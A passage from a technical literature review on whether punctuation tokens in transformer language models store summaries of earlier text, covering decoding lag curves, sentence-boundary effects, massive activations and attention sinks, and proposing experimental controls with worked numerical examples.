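One experiment used newlines to replace all the punctuation in a window of 5 to 105 tokens before a content word in a Wikipedia text, and measured how far the model's probability for that word fell. The control replaced the same number of randomly chosen content words in the same window. The average fall after replacing punctuation was 0.009 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and 0.026 in OPT-1.3B. It exceeded the fall in the control at none of the 20 window lengths for GPT-2, one of 21 for Llama and none of 21 for OPT. Replacing prepositions in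 OPT caused a larger fall than the control at 16 of 21 lengths, so the method could detect an effect for some kinds of word.

These results do not support the idea that models rely especially on punctuation, but the control makes such reliance hard to show. Replacing "dull" with a newline removes the information in that word, while replacing a full stop leaves every word in place. A newline can also mark the end of a sentence, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge, so the models may have used it much as they would have used the full stop. Tokens in the same window can differ in index or in distance from the start of the sentence. The estimates also varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

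Another of their experiments tested whether the effect of commas depends on placing them at clause boundaries. They inserted commas either at approximate clause boundaries or every 10 or 20 tokens, and compared the effects with those of inserting random content words. Commas at the approximate boundaries gave the best results in every model. Eighty tokens before the predicted word, they reduced its probability by 0.007 in GPT-2, while random words reduced it by 0.029. In Llama-3.2-3B, they improved the word's rank among all possible next tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the benefit depends on alignment with syntax, not on the number of commas.

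That would be evidence for a boundary effect with token type held constant, but Dangal and Shakya used a crude rule for finding boundaries. They put a comma wherever one content word directly followed another. In English, many such places are inside a noun phrase, as between "dull" and "film", where no clause ends. They inserted the random words at random positions, so the comparison with commas mixes token type with position. They list this among their limitations and write that "position-matched controls would isolate type-specific effects". They also suggest that function words and punctuation help through the information accumulated in their hidden states, partly because increasing the attention to these tokens brought no consistent improvement, but they did not decode that information in any of their experiments.

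*Do Punctuation Tokens Act as Sinks, Summaries, and Anchors in Transformers?*, a student project description from the University of Oxford, proposes measuring how much models attend to punctuation while "controlling for frequency and position". It also proposes testing whether probes can reconstruct the preceding text from hidden states at punctuation, but it mentions the position control only for attention. The description reports no results.

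## Separating recency from the effect of a sentence boundary

A matched comparison shows how much more information a full stop holds than another token in the same position, but not which part of the earlier text that information comes from. If a probe at a full stop recovers the last two or three words and little else, the full stop probably holds them because they are recent, as any token would. If the probe also recovers the beginning of the sentence much better than a probe at another token would, the full stop looks more like a summary of the sentence.

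### Lag curves

A *lag curve* plots how well a decoder recovers a word against that word's lag, which is the number of tokens back it is. Any measure of decoding works, such as a probe's accuracy or its gain in log-probability. Each token type has its own curve.

If only recency matters, every token type has the same curve. If punctuation gathers information, its curve should be higher across the whole clause it closes, possibly with a step down where the clause begins. An intermediate possibility is that every token, punctuation or not, holds more information about its own sentence than about the previous one.

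A simple formula covers all three cases. For a token of type $k$ at distance $d$ from the start of its sentence, write the gain on the word at lag $\ell$ as

$$L_k(\ell, d) = r(\ell) + (\sigma + \kappa_k)\,[\ell \le d]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the word is in the same sentence as the token and 0 if it is in an earlier one. The function $r$ is the effect of recency, $\sigma$ is the advantage that every token has for words in its own sentence, and $\kappa_k$ is any further advantage for type $k$. In the invented example below, the token is at distance 6, $\sigma$ is 0 or 0.3 nats, and $\kappa$ is 0 or 0.5 nats.

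| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency alone | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Recency and a step for every token | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aggregation at a full stop as well | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A researcher who plotted only the full stop's curve would see a step between lags 6 and 7 in each of the last two rows, so the step is weak evidence for aggregation at punctuation. Better evidence would be a higher curve for the full stop than for another token at the same distance from the sentence start.

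Averaging over sentences of different lengths can also hide a step. If half the full stops are at distance 6 and half at distance 12, the drop of 0.8 nats in the last row becomes two drops of 0.4. With a realistic mix of lengths, it becomes a gentle slope that looks like a recency effect. Plotting a separate curve for each full-stop distance avoids this.

The words being decoded also differ between token types, a difference that minimal pairs remove. The word before "the" is often a preposition, while the word before a full stop is more often a noun or a verb. Nouns and verbs are harder to guess, so the hidden state can contribute more to decoding them.

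### What earlier decoding studies found

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) produced something close to lag curves for very short texts. They generated thousands of sentences with the same five-word structure, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained classifiers to predict the subject's number, gender or animacy from the hidden state at each word. In GPT, a causal model, the classifiers' accuracy was at chance before the subject and nearly perfect after it, declining slightly as the subject became more distant. Animacy was harder to decode at the subject than at the verb or the object, so a lag curve can peak at a longer lag than the shortest one.

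These sentences all follow a single template, so lag and token type cannot vary independently. Klafka and Ettinger concluded from follow-up tests that proximity does not explain all the differences they found, but their main tests covered only the five words and no punctuation.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy on the previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Even the current token became harder to decode. This pattern was much weaker at other tokens.

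Recency cannot explain the difference, because the compared tokens are at the same lag. The paper's explanation is that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word. The paper also tests whether the probes had too little training on names, but the first and middle tokens of names showed a much weaker drop, which counts against that. The tokens were not matched for index, and the name came first in 55% of the prompts, but the same pattern appeared in Wikipedia articles, where names can occur anywhere.

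This makes lag curves for full stops harder to interpret. Earlier research had found that facts about a name are concentrated at its last token, which is also where the probes failed to recover the wording. If a full stop did something similar for a whole sentence, probes might recover the exact words less well there than at an ordinary word, but recover the sentence's meaning better. A low lag curve for wording would therefore not rule out that the full stop summarises the sentence, so researchers should plot a second curve for properties such as the topic or the verdict.

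The token-erasure study used the effect to find units in text. Its score for a stretch of tokens rises if information about tokens inside the stretch fades between layers 1 and 9, and falls if information about earlier tokens also fades. One could apply the same comparison to a clause and the words just before it. But the score has had mixed results. On Wikipedia, 44.9% of the units it found in Llama 2 were names or words split into several tokens, compared with 5% in Llama 3. In one article, its top-scoring unit for Llama 3 began with a full stop and continued with "After the Games she commented", which is not a natural unit.

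Word overlap also did not reliably track meaning in the passages that Zhao and colleagues reconstructed from single hidden states. For 16-token passages and Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap was 0.48, but a language model rated the match in topic at 0.91 out of 1. Among the models they studied, Gemma 7B had the highest word overlap, at 0.64, but the lowest score for preserving names and other key entities, also 0.64. Mistral 7B had an overlap of only 0.55 but scored 0.75 on entities. Overlap was lower for longer passages, but this is not a lag curve because it does not show whether the decoder lost the oldest words or words from throughout the passage. Scoring each word by its distance from the end of the passage would show which.

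*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information blocks of hidden states in the prefix share with the state that determines the next token. Earlier blocks shared less information, but still some. Any test of punctuation has to control for this recency effect, but blocks of tokens are too coarse to show what full stops contribute.

### Integration windows inside the model

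Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, separated recency from sentence boundaries without training a decoder. They changed one word in a text, ran the model on both versions and measured how much each number in the later hidden states changed. They call each of these numbers a unit. If $a$ is a unit's value in the original text and $a^*$ its value after a swap at word $k$, the unit's *integration window* is the average change at each distance $\Delta$:

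$$\theta(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,a(k+\Delta) - a^*(k+\Delta)\,\big|$$

This resembles a lag curve, but it measures influence. A word might change a hidden state a lot even though no simple decoder could trace the change back to the word, or it might cause a small change that is easy to decode.

They applied the method to the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, using 600-word extracts from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The replacement words were ones that another language model considered likely in the context. After dividing each window by its value at distance 0, they found that a mixture of two curves fitted best in every layer:

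$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The first term is a power law, with $a$ now denoting its exponent, and the second is an exponential, which decays much faster. With $b$ at 0.697, the median in layer 6, the exponential falls to 0.2% of its starting value after nine words, while a power law with $a$ at 0.512, the median in layer 12, falls only to 31%. The median weight on the power law, $c$, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, and both curves became flatter in later layers. Later layers therefore draw on text from much further back.

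To test for an effect of sentence boundaries, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and compared the effects of swapping words at equal distances, with and without a boundary in between. Word 12 ends the first sentence and word 13 begins the second, so the effect of swapping word 12 on the state at word 14 crosses the boundary, while the effect of swapping word 13 on the state at word 15 does not. The distance is two words in both cases. If only recency mattered, the two effects would be equal on average.

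The median difference at boundaries rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12, while elsewhere in the text it stayed close to zero. Skrill and Norman-Haignere describe the windows in early layers as tied to position and those in later layers as increasingly tied to structure. They found a similar change in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, whose tokens attend in both directions, and with sentences of 8 or 36 words. An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows and no boundary effect.

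Joining unrelated sentences probably exaggerates the boundary effect, since the previous sentence is of little use for predicting the next. In passages from real paragraphs the effect was somewhat smaller, but it still grew across layers. Groups of noun phrases also produced a boundary effect. Paragraph boundaries did not produce a larger effect than sentence boundaries, but ChatGPT had written the paragraphs, and they did not always differ in topic.

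Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed punctuation and capital letters from all of these texts so that the model would have no easy cue to the boundaries. They found a step for every token, the $\sigma$ of the formula above, averaged over all the words in a sentence. A full stop would therefore probably have a step in its lag curve even if the model treated it like any other token. One could test for aggregation at punctuation by keeping the full stops and comparing their integration windows with those of words at the same distance from the sentence start.

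### A test based on predictions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, studied boundaries through a model's output. They gave the model 100 words of an article and recorded its probabilities for the next word. Then they kept only the last few words intact, which they call the *window*. In separate conditions, they deleted the earlier words, shuffled them, or replaced each with a random word. If the model's predictions hardly change, the words in the window were enough to predict the next word about as the full text did.

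They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and $\ln 2$, or 0.693, when they have no words in common. For example, if the full text gives probabilities of 0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "good", and the altered text gives 0.5 for each, the divergence is 0.102. Liu and Ding call this divergence the *local-prediction deficit*.

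The strength of the design is that it varies the length of the window independently of the distance from the start of the sentence to the word the model has to predict. Both range from 1 to 20 words. A ten-word window covers the whole of a sentence that has run for eight words but only part of one that has run for fifteen. Window length captures recency, and whether the window reaches the sentence start depends on both window length and distance.

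For each distance, Liu and Ding used 1,000 articles from Wikipedia, news and books, choosing places with no full stop or comma between the sentence start and the word to predict. With 20 distances, 20 window lengths and four versions of the context, including the original, this made 1.6 million inputs for each model and language. They tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B in English and Chinese, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

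The deficit fell as the window grew, dropped sharply when the window crossed the sentence boundary, and then levelled off. To check that the drop was more than ordinary recency, they fitted a smooth curve to the deficits for window length $w$ and distance $d$:

$$D(w, d) = w^{-x_1} + d^{-x_2} + x_3$$

This power law fitted better than a linear or an exponential function in most cases. They then compared its errors on either side of the boundary. Suppose the curve predicts deficits of 0.40 just before the window crosses the boundary and 0.38 just after, but the measured values are 0.46 and 0.34. The errors are +0.06 and −0.04, so the boundary accounts for a drop of 0.10 beyond what recency predicts. A smooth curve cannot fit this drop, because the drop occurs at a different window length for each distance.

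Both models had a significant boundary effect in both languages, while a GPT-2 with random weights had none. The effect was larger when the earlier text was shuffled or random than when it was missing. Results in English were similar with 1,000 words of context instead of 100. Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, also gave similar results, though that check used only 100 articles per distance.

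To find the cause of the boundary effect, Liu and Ding removed the last punctuation mark from the input, and the effect almost disappeared. When they replaced the nouns and verbs with random ones, so that the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, the effect shrank but remained. They conclude that the models rely mainly on punctuation to find the boundary, and not on syntax or meaning.

In their last experiment, they studied commas followed by "and", "or" or "but", now counting distance from the comma. Both models had a clear boundary effect in Chinese, but in English it was fairly weak in Qwen and absent in GPT-2. Removing the commas generally weakened the effect, though some of it remained for Qwen in Chinese, perhaps because that model also uses the conjunctions. Liu and Ding suggest that a comma is a better sign of a boundary in Chinese, where a complete sentence typically follows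 it.

### Do models need punctuation to find a boundary?

Skrill and Norman-Haignere still found a boundary effect after removing all punctuation, while Liu and Ding nearly eliminated theirs by removing one mark. They measured different things, which explains part of the discrepancy, since a model's later layers might respond to a boundary without much effect on its predictions. There are at least two other explanations.

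Liu and Ding's measure responds only to a sudden drop between one window length and the next. A full stop marks the boundary in a single token. Without it, the model has to infer the boundary from several words, perhaps a noun that cannot belong to the previous clause and then a verb that confirms it. The benefit of these clues would be spread over several window lengths, and the fitted curve could absorb much of it. A model could therefore be quite good at finding unmarked boundaries and still show almost no sudden drop.

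Removing only the last full stop may mislead a model as well as take away a cue. If the rest of the article has normal punctuation, a missing mark is evidence that the sentence is still going. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's texts had no punctuation, so its absence at a boundary gave no such evidence. Removing every mark from Liu and Ding's articles and measuring the gradual change as well as the jump would help to separate these explanations. For now, Liu and Ding's finding is better evidence that models use punctuation as a boundary cue than that they cannot use other cues.

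### Summary or segmentation

Liu and Ding found that predictions improve abruptly when the window reaches the previous sentence's full stop. This might seem to be evidence for summary points, with the full stop supplying a summary of that sentence.

The altered texts rule out a summary in the full stop's hidden state as the explanation of the drop. When the window has just crossed the boundary, it includes hardly any of the previous sentence. The text before the window is deleted in one condition and replaced with random words in another, so the model never receives the text that the full stop would summarise. The drop still occurs in both conditions. The shuffled text is less clear-cut, since a full stop could still gather the previous sentence's topic from its words in the wrong order.

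A simpler explanation is *segmentation*, in which the full stop marks where the current sentence begins. Suppose the original text is "Anna left early. The film was", and the window contains only "film was", preceded by random words. The model might receive "spoon green Tuesday river film was", where nothing marks "river" and "film" as unrelated. If the window includes the full stop, the model receives "spoon green Tuesday. The film was" and can predict the next word much as it would if the input were only "The film was".

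This also explains why the effect was larger with shuffled or random text than with deleted text, since a boundary marker is more useful when the text on the other side is misleading. It fits the result for meaningless sentences too, because replacing nouns and verbs leaves the markers in place. Completing the sentence inside the window does not seem to be enough to produce the drop. The sentence is completed at the same window length with or without punctuation, but the drop nearly vanished when the punctuation was removed.

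A model could segment text at a full stop, limiting attention to the current sentence, and also store the sentence's meaning there. A compact summary of earlier sentences would be more useful if later tokens attend less to their individual words, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere's windows suggest they may. But Liu and Ding did not examine hidden states, and they list the relation between their windows and the model's internal representations as a question for future work.

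Adding a patching step to their test could distinguish the two roles. In an input with random words before the boundary, a researcher would replace the full stop's hidden states with those it had in the original article. Suppose the deficit is 0.30 without any mark and 0.20 with a full stop after random words. If the deficit stays at 0.20 after patching, the mark is useful only for segmentation. If it falls to 0.12, the full stop's states carry something from the original text that improves the prediction. Patching in the states of an ordinary word from the same position would then show whether this effect is specific to full stops.

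### The parallel with human reading

Readers tend to spend longer on the last word of a sentence, which psychologists call the *wrap-up effect*. The traditional explanation, that readers pause to put the sentence together, is close to the summary-point hypothesis. Warren, White and Reichle (2009), in *Investigating the causes of wrap-up effects*, tested this explanation by tracking eye movements on a word that ended a sentence, ended a clause with a comma, or had no comma after it. They also varied how hard that word was to integrate with the rest of the sentence. Punctuation and integration difficulty both affected reading, but they did not interact. If readers integrate the sentence mainly at punctuation, difficulty should have had a larger effect there, so at least part of the pause seems to be a response to the mark itself.

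Readers do not always pause at the end of a sentence. In *Reverse wrap-up effects by reading scenario, boundary salience, and word position*, Wu and Kit (2026) analysed the eye movements of 98 people reading Chinese and found that they skipped sentence-final words more often than other words and looked at them for less time on first reading. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Wu and Kit suggest that punctuation helps readers to recognise where words end as well as to integrate the sentence.

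Liu and Ding also ran a version of their test on 100 Chinese readers, who saw an article and wrote a short continuation. The word to predict was always ten words into its sentence, the windows were 8 to 12 words long, and the earlier text was either intact or random. The boundary effect was weaker than in the models, and the sharpest fall came at a window of nine words, before the window reached the start of the sentence. Their explanation is that people can infer a boundary from the words near it, while the models depend more on the punctuation mark.

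## Differences between punctuation and words that remain after matching

If a full stop still holds more usable information about the earlier text than a word with the same position and prefix, position cannot explain the gap, so it is an effect of token type. But the gap might not come from a learned summary, because full stops also differ from most words in how much meaning they have, what can follow them, how large some of their hidden states are and how common they are. The two-by-two design separates the effect of the mark from that of the boundary, but any of these differences could still cause either effect.

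### Words have meanings of their own to represent

The hidden state at "film" starts as the vector for "film", and it often has to preserve the word's identity for later tokens that attend to it. A full stop has much less meaning of its own to preserve, so more of its hidden state could represent the earlier text.

The difference may depend more on the relative size of the context information than on room for it. Room is probably not the limit, since a vector can encode over a thousand tokens. Each layer's components first *normalise* the hidden state, which in most current models means rescaling it to a fixed length. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a token part and a context part at right angles to each other. If these have lengths 4 and 3 at a noun, the total length is 5 and the context part is 60% of it. If the token part has length 1 at a full stop and the context part is still 3,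 the total is 3.16 and the context part is 95% of it. After normalisation, the context part is therefore about 1.6 times larger at the full stop than at the noun.

Another problem is that a single probe for all nouns has to decode the earlier text while the part of the representation that encodes the token itself changes from "film" to "acting" to "ending". That part hardly varies at full stops, so a probe can learn to ignore it, as can a probe trained only on occurrences of "film". If the gap between full stops and nouns disappears when each noun has its own probe, the variety of nouns caused it. If the gap remains, the earlier text is harder to decode from nouns even when the noun is fixed.

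If this explanation is right, any token with little meaning should score high, including determiners, which did score well in Razzhigaev and colleagues' ranking. Vague nouns such as "thing" should also score higher than specific ones such as "surgeon". The control is to compare full stops with function words that can follow the same prefix, such as "and" or "but". If these words score as high as the full stop, having little meaning is enough to explain the gap.

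### The next token also shapes the hidden state

Training adjusts the hidden state at each token to help predict what follows. After "The film was", the next word is likely to be one of a few kinds. After a full stop, the next sentence could begin in many ways, but it will probably stay on the same topic, so information about the topic helps predict it.

*Next-token entropy*, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It is 1.39 nats when the probability is spread evenly over 4 tokens and 3.91 nats when it is spread evenly over 50. If full stops hold more information about the topic than words do only because the token after a full stop is harder to predict, words with equally high entropy should hold about as much. Suppose full stops hold 0.50 nats of information about the topic and words in the same positions hold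 0.38, but the words among these with entropy as high as a full stop's hold 0.48. Matching on entropy as well as position then reduces the gap from 0.12 nats to 0.02.

Entropy is only a rough guide to how useful the earlier text is. The next digit of a phone number is hard to predict, but the topic doesn't help. A more direct measure is the average benefit of having the whole prefix instead of only the current token:

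$$b_t = \ln p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t) - \ln p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t)$$

Matching on the model's next-token entropy could also control for too much. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the same token, so matching could remove part of the effect, as could controlling for the next word's loss. Taking the entropy from a second model avoids this circularity. Even then, the type of token affects the entropy, so the matched comparison tests only whether full stops hold more information than other tokens after which the next token is equally uncertain. Researchers should report the gap with and without matching.

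In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found evidence that predictability affects how well upcoming text can be decoded from one hidden state. They inserted a state from GPT-J-6B into another run of the model, at the end of a ten-vector prompt they had trained to bring out the upcoming tokens. The model then predicted the token after next with about 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. Accuracy was 26% where the original model's confidence in its next-token prediction was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Two token types could therefore get different scores because one has more predictable continuations.

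Punctuation did not stand out in Pal and colleagues' results. With the trained prompt, accuracy was 47.8% at punctuation and 51.9% at lower-case tokens that begin with a space, which are mostly whole words or beginnings of words. With a linear map that predicted the later hidden state, accuracy was higher at punctuation, at 28.7% compared with 20.8%. The test set had only about 157 punctuation tokens, so neither difference clearly exceeds sampling error. Pal and colleagues also used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which excludes many of the open continuations after full stops that this explanation is about.

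### Decoding the next paragraph from a line break

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode a whole upcoming paragraph from the double line break before it, which marks a boundary much as a full stop does. They used text written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two decoders:

- The *continuation* decoder needs no training. It puts the break's hidden states from every layer into a nearly empty prompt and lets the model write on.
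- The *autoencoder* decoder uses a linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, to predict a vector that represents the next paragraph. A separate model then turns the vector into text.

They scored the results by cosine similarity to the real next paragraph, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
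| Nearly empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 |
| Model rewrites the paragraph from the full context | 0.82 |

The decoders recovered the subject of the original paragraph better than its details. A language model rated 76% of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs as being in a related field or closer, compared with 4% of those generated from the nearly empty prompt. Only 3% of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs matched the original in more than basic details, compared with 15% of the continuation decoder's.

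These scores come only from the break. To compare the break with other positions, Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics and applied the continuation decoder to the ten tokens on either side of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

The tokens after the break could draw on words from the second paragraph, so their higher score is unsurprising. A few extra tokens of prefix can hardly explain the rise at the break itself. But the continuation decoder measures what the model is about to write, which in the middle of a sentence is the rest of that sentence, so a low score there doesn't mean the hidden state lacks the second topic.

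In a test close to a minimal pair, Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced ordinary tokens near the real break with a double line break and decoded from that. Five tokens before the real break, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, far above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens. Five tokens after it, similarity was 0.31. This suggests that the break token can make the next topic appear earlier, though the two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the score at the real break was 0.62 in this one and 0.48 in the other. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the token has this effect in some cases but not in general.

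### Stored past text and preparation for future text

The model has not yet written the second paragraph when it reaches the paragraph break, so any information the break holds about the second topic comes from earlier text, most likely the instructions. In a related experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. A topic decoded from the break therefore reflects earlier text as well as preparation for later text.

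The hidden state at the paragraph break is not a summary of the paragraph that just ended. In one example, a paragraph about blockchain was followed by one about Mayan architecture, and similarity to the blockchain topic fell from around 0.5 before the break to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the break. A summary of the first paragraph should have made its topic easier to decode, at least if the decoder measured what the hidden state stores.

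A researcher could distinguish storing information about earlier text from preparing for later text by asking a model to write two paragraphs on randomly paired topics, then training two probes at each token, one for each topic. Random pairing ensures that neither topic predicts the other. If only the second-topic probe scores higher at the full stop ending the first paragraph than at a matched word, the model is preparing for the next paragraph. If the first-topic probe also scores higher there, the full stop also holds more information about the paragraph it ends.

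The choice of layer matters too. In the house-cleaning experiment, layers 25 to 35 out of 42 had the most influence on the second paragraph's topic. The output layer had a smaller separate effect, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to the choice of the first word. A probe on the last layer might therefore mostly detect how the next sentence begins.

### Massive activations at some full stops

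Some full stops have highly unusual hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of the numbers in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a number a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was 0.2. These values appear in the same two places in the vector every time, and only at certain tokens:

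| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, Llama 2 13B, MPT |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B, with or without chat training |
| First token, delimiters including commas, and some words such as "and" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

GPT-2 is in the top row, so massive activations probably do not explain the summary points that Chauhan and Geiger found in a fine-tuned GPT-2. In the bottom-row models, "and" and "of" can have massive activations themselves, which makes them less reliable controls for punctuation.

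The massive values carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in one early layer of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the values to their averages over 100 texts, accuracy did not change. The model therefore depends on these values, but only as constants. They suggest that models put such constants at delimiters because overwriting a token with little meaning loses little information. In the first explanation in this section, the same lack of meaning instead leaves full stops more room for information about earlier text.

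The constants cause normalisation to shrink the other numbers in the hidden state. Llama 2 7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers. Suppose two of them are 2,557 and −1,507, the averages for the two largest constants, and all the others are 0.2. Normalisation divides each number by the root mean square, here about 46, so 0.2 becomes 0.004. Without the two massive values, the root mean square would be 0.2 and every number would become 1. Attention and the feed-forward network therefore receive the other numbers at less than 1/200 of their usual size.

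A probe on the original vector can rescale each number separately and recover information that the model's own components can hardly use and that a probe on the normalised vector may miss. Researchers should try both, because a large difference between the results would suggest that the information is present but not readily available to the model at that layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give an account of how this happens in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In the early layers, full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in many attention heads, whatever the context, much like the first token, which has nothing else to attend to. A feed-forward network in an early layer then amplifies a direction that these tokens share, and another layer near the end of the model cancels the result. In the layers between, their vectors are almost identical after normalisation.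 If this is right, these full stops gather less from their sentences in the early layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes part of this account because its approximation of the feed-forward network holds in only a few models.

Full stops nevertheless scored well in Razzhigaev and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B. Their decoder used every layer, so it could have relied on the layers before the massive activations appear or after they vanish. Later full stops, which don't have massive activations in this model, could also have raised the average.

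### High attention with little content

Tokens with massive activations also attract a lot of attention, and tokens that do this are called *attention sinks*. From the third layer of Llama 2 7B onwards, most attention goes to the first token and the first full stop or line break, and what later tokens receive from them is nearly the same each time.

Even if every later token attends to a full stop, that is not evidence that the full stop holds a summary. Ruscio and colleagues found that the positions where a probe could decode the topic received about a thousandth as much attention as the strongest sinks.

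Researchers have made this mistake before with image models. Some of these models have extra tokens called registers, which attract a lot of attention, and their designers thought that registers gathered information about the whole image. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all the registers' hidden states with averages over 10,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four models they tested, so the registers were acting as constants.

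Sinks might still carry some information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the largest component of the sinks' keys reduced performance in models that process sound and video. But the paper interprets the removed component as carrying information that directs attention, which is different from a record of the earlier content.

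### Separating the first full stop from later ones

In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or line break in the input has massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of model, where the massive activations for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." were mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop.

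An average over all full stops mixes the first one in each text with later ones, in proportions that depend on the length of the text. The apparent effect of punctuation can therefore change sign even when the model stays the same. Suppose a probe gets nothing from the first full stop, 0.40 nats from each later one, and 0.35 nats from each matched word. Full stops then average zero in one-sentence reviews and 0.27 nats in three-sentence reviews, both less than the words, but 0.39 nats in fifty-sentence documents, which is more than the words.

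The first full stop also comes early in the text, so researchers need to separate its rank among full stops from its position. They can do this by starting the text with either "Well." or "Well,". If each is two tokens long, the next sentence has the same position in both versions, but its full stop is the second after "Well." and the first after "Well,". A large difference between that full stop in the two versions would show that being first matters. In models that also have massive activations at commas, the second version needs an ordinary word in place of the comma.

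Attention sinks can arise in places other than the first full stop, so checking only that token isn't enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks that form in the middle layers of models from 11 families. The length of the vectors that create these sinks determines how much attention they attract and for how many layers. Researchers should therefore plot the norm (length) of the hidden state for every token type at every layer, and analyse the outliers separately.

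A token with a typical norm can still be an attention sink, so the attention each token receives needs to be checked separately. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

### Frequency and tokenisation

Full stops are among the most common tokens in any training set, so a model has many chances to learn what to compute there. Rare tokens can behave differently because training has barely changed their vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary develops massive activations when placed first in the input. The exceptions were mostly rare characters, whose vectors were still close to their random starting values.

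Attention can also depend on token frequency. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation marks in the translation model NLLB-200 receive attention in proportion to how common they are in the training data. That model has a different architecture and task, so the result may not apply to language models.

If frequency explains the gap, "the" should score about as well as the full stop, and rarer marks should score worse. The full stop is hard to match on frequency because few words are as common. Semicolons are easier to match because many words are about as common. If semicolons score higher than equally common words in the same positions, that would be evidence that punctuation has an effect beyond that of frequency.

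Tokenisers can also change which full stops a study includes. Pochinkov and colleagues note that Llama 3 merges a full stop and a following double line break into one token, while Gemma 2 keeps them separate. In a document with fifty sentences in ten paragraphs, a search for the plain full-stop token could find all fifty full stops in Gemma but miss nine in Llama, because a double line break follows every paragraph except the last. The missing full stops end paragraphs as well as sentences, and a summary might be most useful there. A difference between the two models could then come from which full stops were sampled. Researchers should list every token that contains a full stop and report the merged ones separately.

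The comparison also depends on how the words are tokenised. With Pal and colleagues' trained prompt, lower-case tokens without a leading space, which are often the later pieces of words, had an accuracy of 32.5%. Punctuation was 15 points better than these tokens but 4 points worse than those with a leading space. If a study mixed the two kinds, their proportions could change how punctuation compares with words.

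### Which differences count as aggregation

A token aggregates if it stores more information about the earlier text than its position predicts, whatever the reason. If a model stores the topic at full stops because the next sentence could begin in many ways, that is still aggregation. If words with equally open continuations store as much, they aggregate too, and punctuation is not special. Preparing to predict the next sentence counts only to the extent that it preserves something about the earlier text, such as the topic named in the instructions, so a guess at the next sentence's first word does not count.

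A full stop may gather more information than a noun because it has little meaning of its own, but this would not explain a difference between a full stop and "the", which also has little meaning. The explanation also requires the gap between full stops and nouns to remain when each noun has its own probe. Frequency could also cause aggregation if the model learned to gather more text at common tokens. However, if a probe does better on full stops only because it had more of them to train on, its accuracy is not evidence about the model.

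Massive activations are constant, so they store no information about the text, and neither they nor the attention they attract is aggregation. They can hide aggregation, however, so a poor score at the first full stop in Llama 2 7B does not show whether later full stops aggregate information. Merging tokens does not itself cause aggregation, but a token that combines a full stop with a line break could aggregate information even when a plain full stop does not.

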